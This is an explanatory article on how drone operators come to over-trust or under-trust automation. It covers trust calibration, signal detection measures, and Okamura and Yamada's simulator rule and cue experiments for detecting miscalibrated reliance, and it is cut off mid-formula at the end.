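# Over-trust and under-trust in operators of autonomous drones, and how simulator experiments detect them

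## What it means to trust a drone too much or too little

Autonomous drones can fly a route, photograph the ground and classify what the photographs contain, while a human operator supervises and decides when to step in. That decision depends heavily on trust. An operator over-trusts a drone when she thinks it is more dependable than it is, and under-trusts it when she thinks it is less dependable than it is. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were writing about miscalibrated trust in automation by the 1980s. Studies of drone operators rely on simulators because the experimenter knows exactly how dependable the simulated drone is.

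Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built an online simulator in which participants used a drone to inspect a road for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could accept the drone's automatic inspection or judge the photograph themselves. The drone's image recognition was right 90% of the time in sunshine but 50% of the time in a storm, when the pictures were dark and foggy. For a yes-or-no question, 50% is no better than guessing. Okamura and Yamada told participants that people who inspect by hand succeed about 75% of the time.

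The operator over-trusts the drone if she continues automatic inspection when the storm arrives because she still believes it gets nine in ten checkpoints right. Over the next 20 checkpoints she can expect about 10 correct results, compared with 15 if she inspected them manually. She under-trusts the drone if she keeps inspecting manually after the sky clears because the storm lowered her trust in it. She then gets 15 of the next 20 right, while the drone would have got 18 right, and she takes longer. Okamura and Yamada assumed 15 seconds for a manual inspection and 10 for an automatic one. The harm in each case depends on the gap between the drone's performance and hers, and only indirectly on how wrong her belief is.

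### Trust, reliance and calibration

The drone's reliability is the probability that it does the task correctly under given conditions, which is 0.9 in sunshine and 0.5 in the storm. The operator's manual capability is the probability that she does the same task correctly without the drone, here 0.75. Trust is her belief about how well the drone will do, and reliance is the act of letting it do the task. A researcher who knows the right answers can work out reliability and manual capability by counting how often the drone and the operator are correct. The researcher can also observe reliance, but has to infer trust from what the operator does or reports.

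Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguished trust from reliance after finding that earlier researchers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, an intention or even the state of depending on someone. They borrowed a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it.

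Drone experiments often use a narrower definition of trust. To show that trust exceeds reliability, a researcher must measure both on the same scale, and an attitude is not naturally expressed as a percentage. Okamura and Yamada therefore treat trust as the user's own estimate of the probability that the automatic inspection will succeed. In Lee and See's scheme, that estimate is a belief rather than an attitude, and it leaves out anything the operator feels about the machine beyond its success rate. Lay users may not distinguish these concepts sharply. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's classifications of skin lesions, and the participants struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy.

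Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, reports that the field has no agreed definition of trust. He defines it as a person's propensity to accept vulnerability and still use the automation, as shown by stated intentions or actual use. This definition makes much of reliance part of trust, so readers comparing studies have to check which sense of trust each one uses.

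Trust calibration means adjusting trust to match the system's actual reliability. Lee and See credit the idea to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). Lee and See's graph shows the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with over-trust above it and under-trust, which they call "distrust", below.

An operator's trust should follow changes in the drone's reliability as well as match it on average. If her trust slips from 0.9 to 0.8 while the drone's reliability drops from 0.9 to 0.5, she has what Lee and See call poor resolution: a large change in reliability produces only a small change in trust. Another operator might keep her trust at 0.7 through a day that is half sunshine and half storm. That matches the drone's average reliability for the day, but it is too low in the sunshine and too high in the storm. Lee and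 See call this low temporal specificity, and of these problems it matters most for a drone whose reliability changes with the weather.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

An operator can misjudge the drone and still make the right choice. If she estimates its reliability in sunshine at 0.8 when it is actually higher, she under-trusts it. But she still correctly uses the drone, because 0.8 is higher than her own reliability of 0.75, so her behaviour doesn't reveal the error.

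Operators can also trust a drone the right amount and still rely on it in ways that look wrong. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. In the pothole case, a lack of time instead encourages reliance, because the automatic inspection is quicker. An operator who is racing a deadline or busy with a second task may accept the drone's answer in a storm despite knowing that it is unreliable, which would look like over-trust to an observer. Lee and See also mention that people sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how a machine behaves.

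Self-confidence also affects whether operators use automation. Lee and See summarise a 1994 study by Lee and Moray in which operators leaned towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and towards the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. But self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their own behaviour and performed at exactly the same level. A road inspector who wrongly thinks she is right 95% of the time will inspect by hand in sunshine even if her trust in the drone is accurate and she knows that it scores 90%. For this reason, Okamura and Yamada's formal rule for inferring over-trust from choices includes the operator's manual capability as well as the drone's reliability.

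Reliance also affects trust. With automation that carries out an action, such as a pump controller, operators can watch it work only while they rely on it. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust doesn't fully recover when a faulty controller improves, since operators who have switched to manual control no longer see it working. The inspector who switches to manual in the storm has the same problem, because she sees no automatic results once the sun is out. If she over-trusted the drone instead, she would still see its mistakes, but that would help only if she could recognise them as mistakes.

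### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Over-trust and under-trust describe what an operator believes. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for the behavior that often follows. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people who must work with it, and argued that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

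Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers could have brought. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often make both mistakes.

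Automation bias, a narrower idea, is a tendency to favour what an automated system suggests and to neglect contrary information from elsewhere. Ventura and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where she misses something because the system did not flag it. Our inspector makes a commission error when she reports a pothole that the drone flagged, although the photograph plainly shows a shadow. She makes an omission error when she misses a real hole because the drone marked the road as clear.

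An operator who misses a drone's error may be busy with other tasks rather than too trusting of the drone. Lee and See compare two studies of how well people monitor automation. In a 1993 study, people who had to monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks became poor at detecting its failures. In a 1989 study, operators whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of the failures.

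### Signal detection theory and d′

An overall accuracy of 90% doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error a pothole inspector can make. Signal detection theory separates them by classifying each report as one of four outcomes. If the road has a pothole, reporting it is a hit and reporting a clear road is a miss. If the road is clear, reporting a pothole is a false alarm and reporting a clear road is a correct rejection. The inspector can be a person, a drone or the two together.

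The theory explains these outcomes with two overlapping curves. Even a photograph of a clear road gives some evidence of a pothole, because shadows and wet tarmac look a little like holes. The strength of this evidence across many clear roads forms a bell curve called the noise distribution. Roads with potholes form a second bell curve, the signal distribution, where the evidence is stronger on average. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* describes a decision-maker who has a criterion and reports a signal whenever the evidence is stronger than that criterion. A lower criterion catches more potholes and raises more false alarms, but it doesn't change how far apart the curves are.

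Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of real potholes that the inspector reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clear roads on which the inspector reports a pothole. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The table works through an invented case with 100 photographs of potholes and 100 of clear road.

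| Drone | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 2.56 |
| Sunshine, stricter criterion | 75 | 25 | 3 | 97 | 86% | 2.56 |
| Storm | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

In the storm, the drone reports a pothole equally often whether or not there is one, so its reports carry no information and d′ is zero. The stricter criterion makes the drone miss more potholes and lowers its overall accuracy, but it distinguishes potholes from clear road as well as before. Overall accuracy can also overstate how well someone detects potholes. On a route where 30 of 100 checkpoints have potholes, an inspector who always reports "clear" is right 70% of the time but detects none of them.

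In a short experiment, an operator may meet only two potholes in a storm and find both. That gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. One remedy is to add half a count to the relevant cell, as *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of visual perception, did for hit rates of 1 and false-alarm rates of 0. With so few trials, though, a single operator's d′ is still a rough estimate, so averages over many operators deserve more weight.

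The rarity of potholes also matters. If the sunshine drone from the first row flies over 1,000 stretches of road, of which only 10 have a pothole, it finds 9 of the 10 and raises 99 false alarms on the 990 clear stretches. So 11 of every 12 reported potholes are not there. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attribute many of them to designers who balanced false alarms against misses without considering how rare the condition was. An operator who stops believing this drone's pothole reports is not obviously under-trusting it, because she may have a fair idea of how often they are right.

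### Why the experiments use simulators

To call trust too high or too low, a researcher has to compare it with how reliable the drone actually is, which a real inspection rarely reveals. Okamura and Yamada point out that in practice the system has only the image and its own recognition result, so it would struggle to determine the correct answer during the inspection. In a simulator, the experimenter draws the potholes onto the road images, so she knows which checkpoints have them. She also chooses how often the drone will be right and can start a storm after the sixth checkpoint. Lee and See call this kind of set-up a "microworld", a simplified version of a real system that keeps the essentials and leaves out the complications that would make experimental control impossible.

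When experimenters control a system's reliability, they usually test trust by changing how trustworthy the system is and measuring how much people rely on it. Benk and Sokol (2026) describe this method in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, but criticize it as a general tool. It assumes that somebody knows the correct answer and that the standard for judging the system doesn't change, and they think many real decisions meet neither condition. In their example, a hiker's app correctly recommends the shorter path, which turns out to have no shelter from a thunderstorm. We can't learn much about whether she decided well from whether she trusted the app appropriately. The objection is strong for open-ended decisions, such as whether a flight is worth the risk, but much weaker for identifying potholes, where each picture has a right answer.

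Even when experimenters know a drone's reliability, its operator may have too little evidence to judge it. A drone that is right 90% of the time has about a 53% chance of getting six inspections in a row right, and one that is right 75% of the time has about an 18% chance. After six good results an operator cannot confidently tell the two apart, and if nobody shows her the correct answers, she may not even know that the results were good. Experimenters score her trust against the reliability they set, so unless the display tells her that figure, some of what they record as miscalibration will be reasonable ignorance.

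Simulators also remove most of the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust, since no driver is harmed when a volunteer misses a pothole on a web page. Lee and See did not consider the laboratory findings an artefact of this, because field studies of autopilots, ships and process plants had also found that trust played a role. But they warned that some judgments of trust develop through long experience with a machine and with colleagues, and that laboratory results on these may not apply in workplaces.

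Trust can't be observed directly, so drone experiments look for miscalibration in three ways. Some record whether the operator chooses manual or automatic control, and compare that choice with the one that would have given the better result. Others use an aid that raises alerts, and measure compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance in the narrower sense (not acting while the aid is silent). A third group asks the operator to rate her trust, often after every trial, and checks whether the ratings rise and fall with the drone's actual performance.

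## How a choice between manual and automatic reveals miscalibrated trust

Okamura and Yamada built their pothole simulator to test a rule that detects miscalibrated trust while the operator is still working. At each checkpoint she presses "Auto" or "Manual", and the program compares her choice with the one that suits the weather. If she keeps choosing badly, it shows her a trust calibration cue, a signal that prompts her to reconsider how much she trusts the drone. They first proposed the idea for self-driving vehicles under human supervision, in *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Supervised Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

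Most studies measure trust by asking people about it, usually with a questionnaire. Okamura and Yamada thought this too intrusive for real work, since an inspector can't stop to fill in a form at every checkpoint. A questionnaire after the flight doesn't interrupt her, but her answers may not reflect how much she trusted the drone during a storm. Researchers can record gaze, heart rate or brain activity continuously, but this usually takes special hardware, and nobody has established how closely these signals follow trust. Operators already press buttons to choose manual or automatic control as part of the task, so researchers can record their choices without interrupting them or adding special hardware.

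### Four probabilities and two inequalities

The rule involves four probabilities, which this table labels with single letters.

| Quantity | Meaning | How the researcher gets it |
|---|---|---|
| R, reliability | Probability that the drone inspects a checkpoint correctly | Sets it in the simulator |
| T, trust | The operator's estimate of R | Can't measure it directly |
| M, manual capability | Probability that the operator inspects a checkpoint correctly herself | Estimates it from people's results |
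| C, self-confidence | The operator's estimate of M | Can't measure it directly |

In these letters, over-trust is simply T > R and under-trust is T < R. Okamura and Yamada start from this simple definition, but they can't apply it without knowing T. They therefore replace it with conditions that they can check:

Over-trust: T > C and M > R

Under-trust: T < C and M < R

An operator over-trusts the drone, in this sense, if she thinks it is better at the task than she is, but she is actually better. She under-trusts it if she thinks she is better, but the drone is.

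Her choice indicates whether T or C is larger, but not the value of either. Okamura and Yamada take "Auto" as evidence that she trusts the drone more than herself, and "Manual" as evidence of the opposite. They base this on studies that, like Lee and Moray's, linked this choice to trust and self-confidence.

The comparison between M and R doesn't depend on what the operator believes. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) assumed that dark, foggy pictures would harm the drone's image recognition more than human eyesight, because studies from the late 2010s had found that people coped better than neural networks with blurred and noisy images. They checked this assumption for their own photographs by asking 32 people to inspect them by hand. Those people were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in the storm, while the simulated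 drone was right 88% and 50% of the time. So "Auto" was the better choice in good weather, and "Manual" in the storm. Anyone using the rule with newer software would have to test the assumption again.

Outside a simulator, Okamura and Yamada suggest calculating R from the drone's sensors and algorithms, and estimating M from practice flights. Applying the rule requires knowing only which is larger under the current conditions, not whether a particular photograph shows a pothole. This makes it more practical than a rule that marks every inspection right or wrong.

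Okamura's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), describes the detector as a separate program that works out whether manual or automatic is the better choice and compares the result with the operator's choice. The operator isn't aware of the program as a separate agent and always makes the final decision.

The dissertation and the study with the 32 inspectors use M in place of C, so they define over-trust as T > M and M > R. The two definitions agree only if operators judge their own skill correctly. Okamura and Yamada say in their journal article that their 2018 paper did not clearly distinguish M from C either.

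### The detection algorithm

One wrong choice is weak evidence of over-trust. The operator may have pressed the wrong button, or she may want to see how the drone copes with rain. Okamura and Yamada's algorithm therefore looks at three checkpoints at a time:

1. When the drone reaches a checkpoint, the program works out whether M is greater than R in the current weather.
2. If M is greater and the operator presses "Auto", the program gives the checkpoint a flag of 1. Otherwise the flag is 0.
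3. If the current flag is 1, the program adds up the flags of the previous two checkpoints.
4. If that sum is at least 1, the program shows a cue.

No cue can appear before the third checkpoint of the flight. Suppose that the storm begins after checkpoint 6, and an operator then makes these six choices:

| Checkpoint | Choice | Flag | Sum of the previous two flags | Cue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Auto | 1 | 0 | No |
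| 8 | Manual | 0 | 1 | No |
| 9 | Auto | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 | Manual | 0 | 1 | No |
| 11 | Manual | 0 | 1 | No |
| 12 | Auto | 1 | 0 | No |

The operator makes her first wrong choice at checkpoint 7. She has no earlier flags because "Auto" was the correct choice in the sunshine. At checkpoint 9 she makes her second wrong choice in three checkpoints, and the cue appears just after she presses the button. Her choice at checkpoint 12 is also wrong, but the program ignores it because she inspected checkpoints 10 and 11 by hand.

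If she had also pressed "Auto" at checkpoint 8, these steps would have produced a cue there. Okamura and Yamada's published cue rates start at checkpoint 9, so their program apparently gave no cue until all three checkpoints fell within the storm.

Because of the window, an operator who often relies on the drone in a storm is more likely to see a cue than one who lapses occasionally. If she presses "Auto" at random with probability q throughout a long storm, the chance of a cue at any given checkpoint is q × (1 − (1 − q)²). That is 7% if she uses the drone a fifth of the time, 38% if she uses it half the time and 89% if she uses it nine times in ten. But an operator who presses "Auto" at every third checkpoint never sees a cue. If she is right 75% of the time by hand and the drone is right 50% of the time, this habit lowers her expected accuracy from 75% to 67%.

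This version detects only over-trust. The version that Okamura and Yamada used with the 32 inspectors' estimates also flags a choice of "Manual" when the drone is better. It keeps those flags in a separate list, so a wrong "Auto" during the storm can't count as evidence of under-trust once the storm ends.

### Errors in trust that the rule misses

An operator might think the drone is right 99% of the time when it is actually right only 85% of the time, and correctly believe that she is right 75% of the time herself. Her trust is 14 percentage points too high, but "Auto" is still the better choice, so M > R is false and the program flags nothing.

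More generally, suppose an operator judges her own skill correctly and chooses whichever option she thinks is more accurate. The rule then detects over-trust only when her manual capability (M) lies between the drone's true reliability (R) and her higher estimate of it (T), so that R < M < T. It detects under-trust only when T < M < R. Under these assumptions, everyone the rule flags has miscalibrated trust, but the rule misses many others who do too.

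The rule can therefore miss a large error and catch a small one. Suppose an operator's skill matches the 32 inspectors' averages. In the storm, she thinks the drone is right 75% of the time when it is right only 50% of the time, so she overestimates it by 25 points. But she believes she is right 79% of the time, so she inspects by hand and gets no cue. In good weather, she thinks the drone is right 82% of the time when it is right 88% of the time. Her estimate is only six points too low, but it is just below her own 83%, so she inspects by hand and the program flags her for under-trust.

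Missing these errors does no harm if the aim is to get the next checkpoint right, but it matters more if conditions are about to change. Suppose haze gradually lowers the drone's reliability from 85% to 70%. An operator who still estimates it at 99% will keep pressing "Auto" after she should have switched, and the program can flag her only once she has started making worse choices. A researcher who had asked for her estimate in clear weather would have detected her over-trust before it affected her choices.

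Benk and Sokol observe that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts are distinct. The distinction applies to this program, which directly detects reliance that doesn't suit the conditions. Miscalibrated trust is one explanation for that reliance.

### When the rule accuses the wrong person

An operator can trust the drone the right amount and still trigger a cue because she underrates herself. Suppose she knows the drone is right only 50% of the time in the storm, and thinks she would be right 40% of the time when the true figure is 75%. She presses "Auto", and the program records over-trust. She would learn nothing new from a warning about the drone, because her mistake is about her own ability. Okamura and Yamada reduced this risk by giving participants the 75% average, but an average doesn't show an operator how good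 she is herself.

The program has a similar problem, because it uses a group average to determine whether a particular operator is better than the drone. The 32 inspectors averaged 83% in good weather, but Okamura reports a standard deviation of 15 points. If individual skill followed a bell curve with that spread, about 37% of people would beat the drone's 88%. They would be right to inspect by hand, but the program would label them as under-trusting. The true share is probably lower, since each score covers a limited number of photographs and some of the spread must be luck. The same calculation for the storm puts only about 3% of people below the drone's 50%. The program's labels of over-trust in this experiment are therefore much more reliable than its labels of under-trust.

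Operators may also press "Auto" to save time. In the first experiment, Okamura and Yamada asked participants to inspect 22 checkpoints in 510 seconds. An automatic inspection took 10 seconds and a manual one took 15, and the researchers expected the flight to the next checkpoint to take another 10. Including flights, 22 automatic inspections would take 440 seconds and 22 manual ones would take 550, so participants could do at most 14 manually and still finish in time. Since 16 checkpoints came after the storm began, anyone who wanted to finish had to choose "Auto" at least twice in the storm, even if they had little trust in it.

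The later experiment gave participants ample time, 20 minutes for 24 checkpoints. They still had a reason to prefer the faster button, because the instructions said their score would depend on completion time as well as correctness.

Okamura and Yamada respond that participants in the first experiment inspected more checkpoints by hand once they saw cues, even though this took longer. They conclude that the time difference did not critically affect people's decisions. This is reasonable evidence about the participants who switched, but much weaker evidence about those who kept pressing "Auto" after several cues, because they may have been the ones who cared most about finishing.

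Mood can also mislead the program. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) argue that anger, distraction or frustration can look like distrust, and that a robot should then not try to change the person's trust. They had not yet tested whether a robot could tell the difference, but their preliminary results suggest that a mistaken cue could do harm by lowering trust in a robot that deserves it. In an online search-and-rescue game, players decided after each round whether to accept a robot's findings. When a robot that had been scoring well said it would not be able to identify targets accurately in the next round, the number of players who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13.

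### Allowing for time, effort and stakes

Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people use automation for reasons other than accuracy, such as finishing sooner or reducing their workload. In their journal article, they suggest multiplying M by a coefficient γ that represents how much the person wants to do the task by hand. This coefficient is below 1 for someone who would rather be doing something else and above 1 for someone who prefers manual work.

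Okamura develops a more general version based on expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the notation used here:

EU(auto) = R × U(drone right) + (1 − R) × U(drone wrong)

EU(manual) = M × U(operator right) + (1 − M) × U(operator wrong)

The program now compares the options by expected utility instead of by how likely each is to be right. If every correct result is worth 1 and every wrong result 0, the formulas reduce to R and M, which gives the original rule.

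In the storm, let R be 0.5 and M be 0.75. Suppose that a correct report is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and 3 points are deducted for the time and effort of a manual inspection. "Auto" has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. "Manual" gives 7 points if the operator is right and −3 if she is wrong, so its expected utility is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × (−3) = 4.5. "Auto" is now the better choice, and the program shouldn't classify that choice as over-trust. If 10 points were deducted for a wrong report, because a missed pothole could cause a crash, the expected utility would fall to 0 for "Auto" and 2 for "Manual". She should then inspect by hand despite the effort.

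Okamura applies the idea to self-driving cars. A driver who enjoys driving gets extra utility from manual control. In a zone that bans autonomous driving, the utility of the automatic mode drops to zero. Okamura adds a third option for a driver who wants to send text messages, in which the car drives while the driver types. This option has four outcomes, depending on whether the driving and the texting each succeed. He presents all this as a concept that still needs empirical testing.

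The extension avoids wrongly flagging some operators as miscalibrated, but it makes their choices harder to interpret. Okamura changes only the comparison between M and R, and still takes "Auto" to mean that the operator trusts the drone more than herself. But the operator who values her effort at 3 points can press "Auto" even when she knows she is more accurate than the drone, so her choice no longer shows that T > C.

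Researchers also have to measure the utilities independently, because otherwise they could explain away any choice by assuming that the operator strongly disliked manual work. Okamura and Yamada suggest finding γ through experiments in which people do a second task at the same time, which would at least set its value before researchers apply the rule to anyone. It is also unclear whose utilities should count. The driver is the one who enjoys driving, but the authorities decide where automatic driving is forbidden. Similarly, a drone operator who cuts corners to finish early may be acting in her own interests but against her employer's.

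### Where the rule applies

Okamura sets three conditions for using the method. The person and the machine must each be able to do the whole task. The person must choose between them repeatedly. Performance must be the main goal, so that a rational person picks whichever option she expects to perform better.

According to Okamura, airport baggage screening, computer-assisted medical diagnosis and cars that let the driver take over meet these conditions. A fully autonomous car doesn't, because its passenger can only accept the ride or stop it. The same would be true of a drone whose operator could reject its pothole report but couldn't inspect the road herself.

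Okamura compares this choice to a two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown and changing odds. A sensible gambler sometimes tries the machine that currently looks worse, in case its odds have improved. An operator who occasionally tests the drone in bad weather does the same, but the program counts each test as a wrong choice. The three-checkpoint window prevents the program from mistaking her tests for miscalibrated trust only if she spaces them far enough apart.

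The performance condition also requires people to judge their own manual performance reasonably well. Okamura cites earlier research in which they did, but Liu, Fuld and Wickens's experiment found misplaced self-confidence. Researchers who use the rule would do better to measure self-confidence than to assume it is accurate.

### Measuring the gap between trust and reliability

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using the simple definition of miscalibration, trust minus reliability. For the operator who rates an 85% reliable drone at 99%, the gap is +0.14, whichever button she presses. This method requires operators to rate their trust under the particular conditions being studied. Ventura and colleagues note that much research still measures overall trust, which can't show whether trust matches what the system can do.

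Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a measure of miscalibrated trust into a chatbot that advised on hiring, finance and law. Their program estimates the person's trust and the system's trustworthiness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the second from the first. It reports over-trust if the difference exceeds a threshold and under-trust if the difference falls below the negative of that threshold. A difference of 0.14 would count as over-trust with a threshold of 0.1 but as well-calibrated trust with a threshold of 0.2.

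Ding and colleagues had trouble getting good estimates of trust and trustworthiness, the two numbers whose difference is meant to show miscalibration. Their estimate of trust depends mostly on behaviour, with about 85% of the weight on whether the person accepts the chatbot's output and only 15% on her own ratings. Their estimate of trustworthiness starts from a general benchmark and then changes according to an observer's judgments, which are not measurements of how good the answers are. After 144 logged steps in 15 sessions, they found that the starting benchmark didn't reflect the task, and that adjusting the thresholds for risk didn't make the program respond differently to risk. They concluded that the test for miscalibration should use the underlying evidence rather than the difference between two summary numbers. Drone simulators avoid much of this difficulty because the experimenter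 sets the automation's reliability.

*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cleaner experiment. About 100 people would play an online game in which they sort shapes on a conveyor belt. The game would first adjust the belt's speed until each player could sort 80% of the shapes alone. It would then introduce a robot called Otto, and players could hand it any share of the work. Otto would sort 20%, 50% or 80% of its shapes in time, depending on the round. After every 20 pieces, the game would pause and ask players how much they trusted Otto and their own ability.

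This design addresses two weaknesses of the button-press rule. Setting the speed separately for each player removes the need for a group average. Asking about both trust and self-confidence would let the researchers distinguish a player who overrates Otto from one who underrates herself.

Goroza and colleagues also plan to compare the share of work that players delegate with Otto's capability. This comparison needs care because the best share to delegate is not generally equal to the machine's reliability. In the sunny condition of Okamura and Yamada's experiment, an operator who used the 90% reliable drone at 90% of checkpoints and was right 75% of the time at the rest would average 88.5%, compared with 90% if she used the drone at every checkpoint. In the storm, using the 50% reliable drone at half the checkpoints would give her 62.5%, compared with 75% if she did them all by hand. Sharing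 makes more sense in Goroza and colleagues' game, where players can't keep up alone, but the right share depends on the workload as well as Otto's capability.

The same caution applies to Fukuchi and Yamada's *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023). They criticise the button-press rule for counting only past wrong choices and ignoring what people have seen the AI do. They compare the predicted probability that someone will choose the AI with the probability that it will succeed. In their task, the AI's estimated chances of success clustered near 0% and 100%. At those extremes, matching the AI's success rate and always choosing the better option lead to almost the same choices.

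## Inspection experiments: what operators did when the weather changed

Okamura and Yamada tested their detection rule in two online experiments with the pothole drone, both published in 2020. In the first, the weather changed from good to stormy, and they compared four kinds of cue. In the second, the weather changed twice, so participants could trust the drone too little as well as too much.

### One storm and four kinds of cue

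For the first experiment, Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people aged 20 to 69 through a crowdsourcing company. Participants used two cursor keys to steer the drone along a route of 30 checkpoints. Ten of the checkpoints had potholes, which appeared as dark brown patches on a photograph of the road. The researchers told participants that the automatic inspection was very reliable, but that its reliability could vary with weather and light. After three practice checkpoints, participants inspected six in good weather. Then they heard thunder, the view darkened, and the drone's reliability dropped from 90% to 50%.

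An indicator in the bottom left corner of the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection currently was. Participants who pressed "Auto" also saw the drone's answer and the photograph for three seconds, so they could spot some of its mistakes if they paid attention, but they were never told the correct answer.

Okamura and Yamada assigned participants at random to five groups. All five groups had the indicator, and four of them also got a cue whenever the algorithm detected over-trust:

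- The visual cue was a red warning triangle that pointed downwards.
- The audio cue was a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz, which the researchers expected people to hear as a sign that the drone was unsure.
- The verbal cue was a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea."
- The cartoon cue was an animated drone with an unhappy face.

The tone played once, and the other cues appeared next to the "Auto" button for two seconds. Each cue came just after the participant pressed the button, so it could influence only later choices.

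The results cover the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. In this table, "good weather" means checkpoints 1 to 6 and "storm" means checkpoints 10 to 15. Okamura and Yamada left checkpoints 7 to 9 out of the comparison because the cues had not yet had a chance to work.

| Group | People | Manual rate, good weather | Manual rate, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
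| No cue | 28 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Visual | 18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Audio | 22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Verbal | 29 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Cartoon | 19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Without a cue, participants inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% in storms, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the verbal cue, the rate rose from 17% to 63%. Even this group left more than a third of the storm checkpoints to the drone, although it did no better there than a coin toss.

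### Which cues worked

In all four groups with cues, the manual rate was significantly higher in the storm than in good weather. This does not by itself show that every cue worked, though some readers concluded that it did. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, Taylor (2022), of the company SoarTech, summarised the result as "any kind of TCC [trust calibration cue] improved trust calibration". Taylor used the experiment as a basis for designing displays to help fighter pilots judge an autonomous dogfighting system.

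In direct comparisons between groups, the verbal group had a significantly higher manual rate during the storm than both the group without cues and the group with the cartoon. No other difference between groups was significant, so the experiment didn't establish that the triangle, the tone or the cartoon was better than no cue.

These three cues may still have had some effect. The visual group's manual rate was 0.15 higher than that of the group without cues, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.37. The visual cue might have done nothing or worked nearly as well as the verbal one.

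The audio group did not differ significantly from the group without cues, but neither did the visual and cartoon groups, which had lower manual rates than the audio group. To explain the audio group's result, Okamura and Yamada suggest that the noise of the drone and the thunder drowned out the tone, but the results give no particular reason to single out the tone as a failure.

They attribute the verbal cue's success to its content, since it was the only cue that mentioned the participant's choice. A red triangle might mean that the drone has a fault or that the weather is dangerous. They tentatively propose that a cue should be easy to notice and should point the user towards what she could do next. This is plausible, but they tested only one example of each kind of cue. The difference between the two might have disappeared if the triangle had been labelled "check by hand" or the balloon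 had said only "Warning".

The groups may also have differed before the cues began. At checkpoint 9, when the first cues appeared, the algorithm flagged 78% of the visual group but 48% of the verbal group. The cues could not yet have affected those choices, so the verbal group seems to have relied less on automatic inspection from the start of the storm. Comparing the verbal group with the cartoon group is safer, because the algorithm flagged a similar share of the cartoon group (53%) at checkpoint 9. By checkpoint 15, it flagged 7% of the verbal group and 63% of the cartoon group.

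### The people who flew off course

The analysis leaves out 78 of the 194 participants (40%) because they accidentally steered the drone far from the checkpoints and ran out of time. The results therefore describe people who could handle the simulator rather than everyone who tried it. The published totals imply that 69% of the men stayed in the analysis but only 51% of the women.

Losing so many people also weakens the random assignment. If the five groups started out about equal, with roughly 39 members each, the analysis kept about three quarters of the verbal group and the group without cues, but only about half of the visual and cartoon groups. Okamura and Yamada don't report the starting sizes, so the groups might instead have been uneven from the start.

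The exclusions are unlikely to have created the gap of 0.41 between the verbal group and the group without cues. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, at 29 and 28, and their manual rates had differed by only 0.02 in good weather, a few minutes earlier in the same flight. All five groups had similar manual rates at that point, before any cues appeared.

### Why accuracy improved

The verbal group was right at 72% of the storm checkpoints, compared with 60% for the group without cues. This gain is what we would expect if the cue changed how often people inspected by hand and nothing else. Participants who inspected manually in the storm were right 86% of the time, and the drone was right 50% of the time. If m is the manual rate, the expected accuracy is

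accuracy = 0.86 × m + 0.50 × (1 − m)

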